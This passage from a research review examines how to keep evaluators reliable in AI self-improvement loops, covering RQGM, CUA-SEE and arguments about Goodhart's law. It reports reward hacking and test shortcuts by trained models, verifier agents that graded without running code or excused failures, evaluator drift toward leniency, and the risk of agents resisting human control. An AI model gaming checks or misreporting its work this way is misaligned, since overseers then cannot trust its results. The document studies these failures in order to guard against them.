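| With the monitor | 0.6% | 60.5% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell with the monitor, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheated. Late in the unmonitored training, the rate of passing without a shortcut dropped sharply, while the test pass rate could still be high. This is the paper's best evidence that a fixed signal becomes less reliable as training continues. But the monitor was also used to determine which results counted as honest, so a shortcut missing from its list would count as a success. The comparison was with training without a monitor, so it doesn't show how much updating the list contributed.

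For web pages, the team compared static judges, which were given only code and screenshots, with an interactive judge. The interactive judge plans a series of clicks and other actions, runs them in a browser, and scores the recording against a checklist. Models trained with the static judges learned to write ever longer code, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on the outputs that the interactive judge rated best, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

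The third verifier was the user. A language model labelled about 536,000 exchanges between the company's engineers and a coding assistant by whether the engineer's next message showed approval or rejection. Of the messages after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. A model trained away from what users had rejected scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations. Discarding the rejected parts instead made the model worse, probably because they also contained useful work. The main results came from benchmarks, so they do not show whether users were more satisfied.

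When the task was to build a whole program from a specification, the verifier was another agent that wrote a checklist, tested the program and scored it. Early versions often read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or made excuses for failed tests. The verifier's accuracy was the share of cases in which it picked the best of up to four programs, as judged by the original projects' tests. Better instructions raised accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%, but still more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%.

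The team used the agent's scores to choose 9,139 of 19,050 training examples. The model trained on them scored 23.5 on a program-building benchmark, against 21.6 with a random selection of the same size. Training on all the examples reached 24.8, so selecting them with the agent made training more efficient but did not produce the best model.

Only the bug-fixing experiment updated its verifier during training. The other experiments show that a better verifier helps, but not that every fixed verifier eventually fails.

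### An evaluator that changes in steps

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, put the evaluator inside a self-improvement loop. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the pooled results of all their descendants. Each version in its archive contains task agents, evaluators and a meta agent that edits the code of all of them. The loop works as follows:

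1. The system freezes one evaluator, such as an AI reviewer of research papers. This evaluator grades every candidate until the next checkpoint, so the standard does not move during that period, called an epoch.
2. Meanwhile, the meta agent's edits produce new task agents and also new evaluators, which become challengers.
3. The system tests the evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For paper review, the anchor consists of real decisions to accept or reject papers. For mathematical proofs, it consists of grades that people gave.
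4. At the checkpoint, the evaluator with the best result on the anchor takes over. A tie keeps the incumbent.
5. If the evaluator changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents' code and their results on ordinary tests.

The comparison on the anchor uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, so that a challenger cannot win with a short lucky streak. The estimate is a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect judgements. At the 5th percentile, a challenger that was right on all of 5 cases gets 0.61, while an incumbent that was right on 80 of 100 gets 0.73 and keeps its place.

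When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores after replacing the evaluator, the new ranking of agents had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the previous one, so the new evaluator barely affected the search. Deleting the old scores changed the ranking permanently, although the best lineage survived.

Deletion also costs money, because the new evaluator has to grade old work again. The system limits the regrading by grading saved outputs only when the search returns to them, and by spacing the checkpoints increasingly far apart. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, a run of 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 repeated ones, whereas changing the evaluator after every evaluation could require about 500,000.

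On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system used both the benchmark's tests and an evolving code reviewer. Its best agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. These percentages could come from as few as 28 tasks, which would make the lead two tasks. The fixed-evaluator search also had no code reviewer, so the gain could come from having a second signal as well as from letting it evolve. On Polyglot, the lead was smaller (71.7% compared with 69.9%), but the system used fewer tokens.

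The largest gain was in writing research papers, for which no automatic test exists. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers from an RQGM writer and 21.8% of those from a writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer, at about the same search cost. One of the four was RQGM's own reviewer, and without it the averages were 42.0% and 25.7%. But no human reviewer read the papers, and the AI reviewers disagreed widely. One accepted 2% of the RQGM writer's papers and another accepted 81%.

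On olympiad proofs, the best RQGM prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search and 4.07 for a hand-designed system. The hand-designed system earned full marks more often, and all these differences are small relative to their margins of error.

### Comparing scores when the standard moves

Developers can still measure progress after changing the evaluator if they regrade earlier versions of the agent with the new one. Suppose version 10 scores 70 under one evaluator and version 20 scores 65 under its stricter replacement. Those two scores aren't comparable, but if the new evaluator gives version 10 a 50, version 20 is better by 15 points, at least by the new standard.

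RQGM compares agents scored by an evolving evaluator only with others from the same epoch. Evaluators and coding agents can be compared across epochs because their anchors stay the same. Paper writers and provers have no such anchor, so Iacob and colleagues took the best agent of each kind from every epoch and had a fixed panel grade them all after the search.

A more serious objection is that the evaluator can drift. If a loop chose evaluators by how highly they rated its agents, it could end with a lenient evaluator and a useless agent. In a post about an earlier version of the work, Iacob and colleagues describe this danger as a system with "no floor" and propose the anchor to prevent it. They also acknowledge that the anchor ties the evaluator only to what its cases can measure. A reviewer can match past decisions on human papers and still misjudge a kind of paper that only a later agent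 would write.

RQGM therefore also scores new evaluators on cases from the search itself. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. In RQGM, each time the evaluator was replaced, the next round of evaluators earned credit for rejecting AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the real decisions. But it accepted only about 32% of the papers in a set where the true rate was 50%, so it was less biased toward AI writing but too strict overall. Equal acceptance rates are also the right target only if the AI-written and human-written papers are equally good.

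*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system with a much smaller anchor of ten reference items. The system evolves a metric from small programs that each detect one kind of flaw, and the metric has to agree with the ten items. To guard against a metric that fits them by luck, the system also audits it on separate items that the metric loop never reads.

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests other controls against drift. Its system, CUA-SEE, starts with 100 desktop tasks, such as changing a browser's privacy settings, and makes them harder over four rounds. The agents do not improve themselves, so the experiment tests only whether a changing benchmark can remain reliable.

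Each round changes the tasks and their checks but keeps the same applications, software for reading their state, difficulty scale, rules for validating a verifier and 50-step limit. The system records whether it keeps, modifies or removes each check in the old verifier, and adds checks for new requirements. One agent writes the verifier, and another separately produces a finished example that should pass. The verifier must reject the starting state and accept the finished one, and each agent reviews the other's work.

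Two of the five agents in the study had no influence on how the tasks changed. Between the first and fourth rounds of changes, their scores fell by 12.0 and 13.4 points, while the other three agents' scores fell by 11.2 to 17.1. The tasks therefore seem to have become harder for all five agents, not only for those whose failures shaped them.

People also judged 400 runs by the agent Kimi-K2.6 and agreed with the verifiers on 84% of them. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds, whereas drift would have lowered it. Part of the rise could be due to harder tasks, though, because lower pass rates can make agreement by chance more likely. Two judges who each pass 40% of runs at random will agree 52% of the time, and if each passes only 20%, they will agree 68% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that their controls rule out drift, but the human check covered only one agent, and the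 verifiers still made mistakes where the software could not read everything that mattered.

### Whether to limit optimisation in principle

If nobody can keep an evaluator reliable, designers could optimise less. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are all limited.
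2. The objective never fully captures what the developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation, the gap between the two can make further gains on the objective harmful. Whether this happens depends on whether very large errors are more common than very large gains in true quality.
4. Developers cannot find the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the very goal they are unable to write down.

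They conclude that developers should stop early, with a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity. They expect the harm from capable agents to include resistance to human control, which might be irreversible.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third rests on theorems about particular probability distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. They call the harmful case a "plausible default" because errors can grow in any direction the objective doesn't constrain. This suspicion is reasonable, but they have not measured how common large errors are in a real system. In a self-improvement loop, a rare scorer bug like the one described earlier can produce the same effect, even though scores have a maximum.

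The fourth step is weaker for loops that edit a harness, because designers can often notice when they have passed the breaking point, even if they did not know it in advance. In the majority-vote experiments, for example, separate benchmarks revealed the decline, and a designer who sees such a decline can restore an earlier version. A limit set in advance is most justified where the damage is irreversible or where the outside measure is failing too.

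A fixed limit is also hard to set in practice, because we can't tell whether a given margin is large enough if we can't locate the breaking point. Capping the number of candidates is still a precaution with little downside, especially when the last hundred candidates have raised the visible score but not the hidden one.

### The "Goodhart Singularity"

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), the writer and podcast host Tom Reed asks what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves inside a data centre, with little outside contact. He expects them to get better at their evaluations without becoming superhuman at most real work. Reed warns readers of "bombastic claims advanced, often flippantly", but his argument is clear enough to examine premise by premise.

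His first premise is that AI systems become good at what they practise, so skill in AI research will not automatically bring skill in, say, running a company. Some results in self-improvement suggest that skills can transfer. Meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced better graders of mathematics. In another RQGM experiment, agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers then used the designs to train it to jump. When the walking tasks grew harder during the search, all five searches produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same. But unlike running a company, grading mathematics and designing rewards are still close to the tasks the agents had practised.

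The second premise is that the necessary data does not exist. The internet contains a lot of advice about running a company but few records of the work itself. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example does not help if there are no examples. He makes an exception for programming, because the text is itself the work.

The third premise is that AI systems cannot simulate the missing data. Whether people will buy a product depends on preferences that they reveal only when someone offers it to them. Reed also points to the SWE-bench patches that passed the tests but that maintainers would have rejected. He argues that an isolated system would need varied real problems even to develop a method for learning quickly after its release, because without them it could not tell a good method from a bad one.

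This premise is strongest for work whose success depends on other people's choices, and much weaker for mathematics, where a proof checker inside the data centre gives reliable answers. Agents that improve in isolation also do not always end up chasing the score. AIDE²'s agents hacked less over successive generations when the system selected them on private data, though someone had to supply that data, and it covered only machine-learning tasks.

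Deployment would not solve the problem by itself either, because sales, ratings and signups are also proxies that agents can game, as the simulated customer-service agent did with its refunds. Real use provides information that no benchmark does, but someone still has to decide what counts as success.

### What people still have to supply

Every evolving evaluator described here depends on human judgement somewhere. RQGM's anchors for papers and proofs are human decisions and grades. CUA-SEE began with human-written tasks, and people checked its verifiers. As agents improve, these anchors and tasks go out of date. Models can write new tasks, but an agent and an evaluator built on the same model may share blind spots. Some new cases should therefore come from other sources, such as recent human work or failures that users report.

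People also have to say what they want, and they often can't do so in advance. The Qwen Team notes that someone may discover an expectation only when a result violates it. In the checkout example, the shop's owner might not think to specify that a coupon must not make a price negative until a customer buys a $3 item. A model can apply the new rule to every later version, but the owner has to say whether to charge nothing or refuse the coupon.

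Inspecting every result would take too long, so it makes sense to start where the signals disagree. A disagreement does not show which signal is wrong. The Qwen Team found that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among bug-fixing tasks that a model never solved than among those it usually solved. A designer who assumed that the unsolved tasks were just hard would have blamed the agent for faults in the evaluation. People should also inspect a random sample of cases where all the signals agree, because a weakness that the signals share produces no disagreement.

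A schedule like RQGM's would keep this work manageable. If the spacing between checkpoints doubles each time, the evaluator can change at only about ten points in a run of 1,000 evaluations. Before each of the last few checkpoints, people could judge 100 fresh outputs from the current best agents and compare their verdicts with those of the old and new evaluators. If an evaluator agrees with people about 85% of the time, the standard error of that rate over 100 cases is about 3.6 percentage points, which is small enough to catch a large decline in agreement but not a small one.
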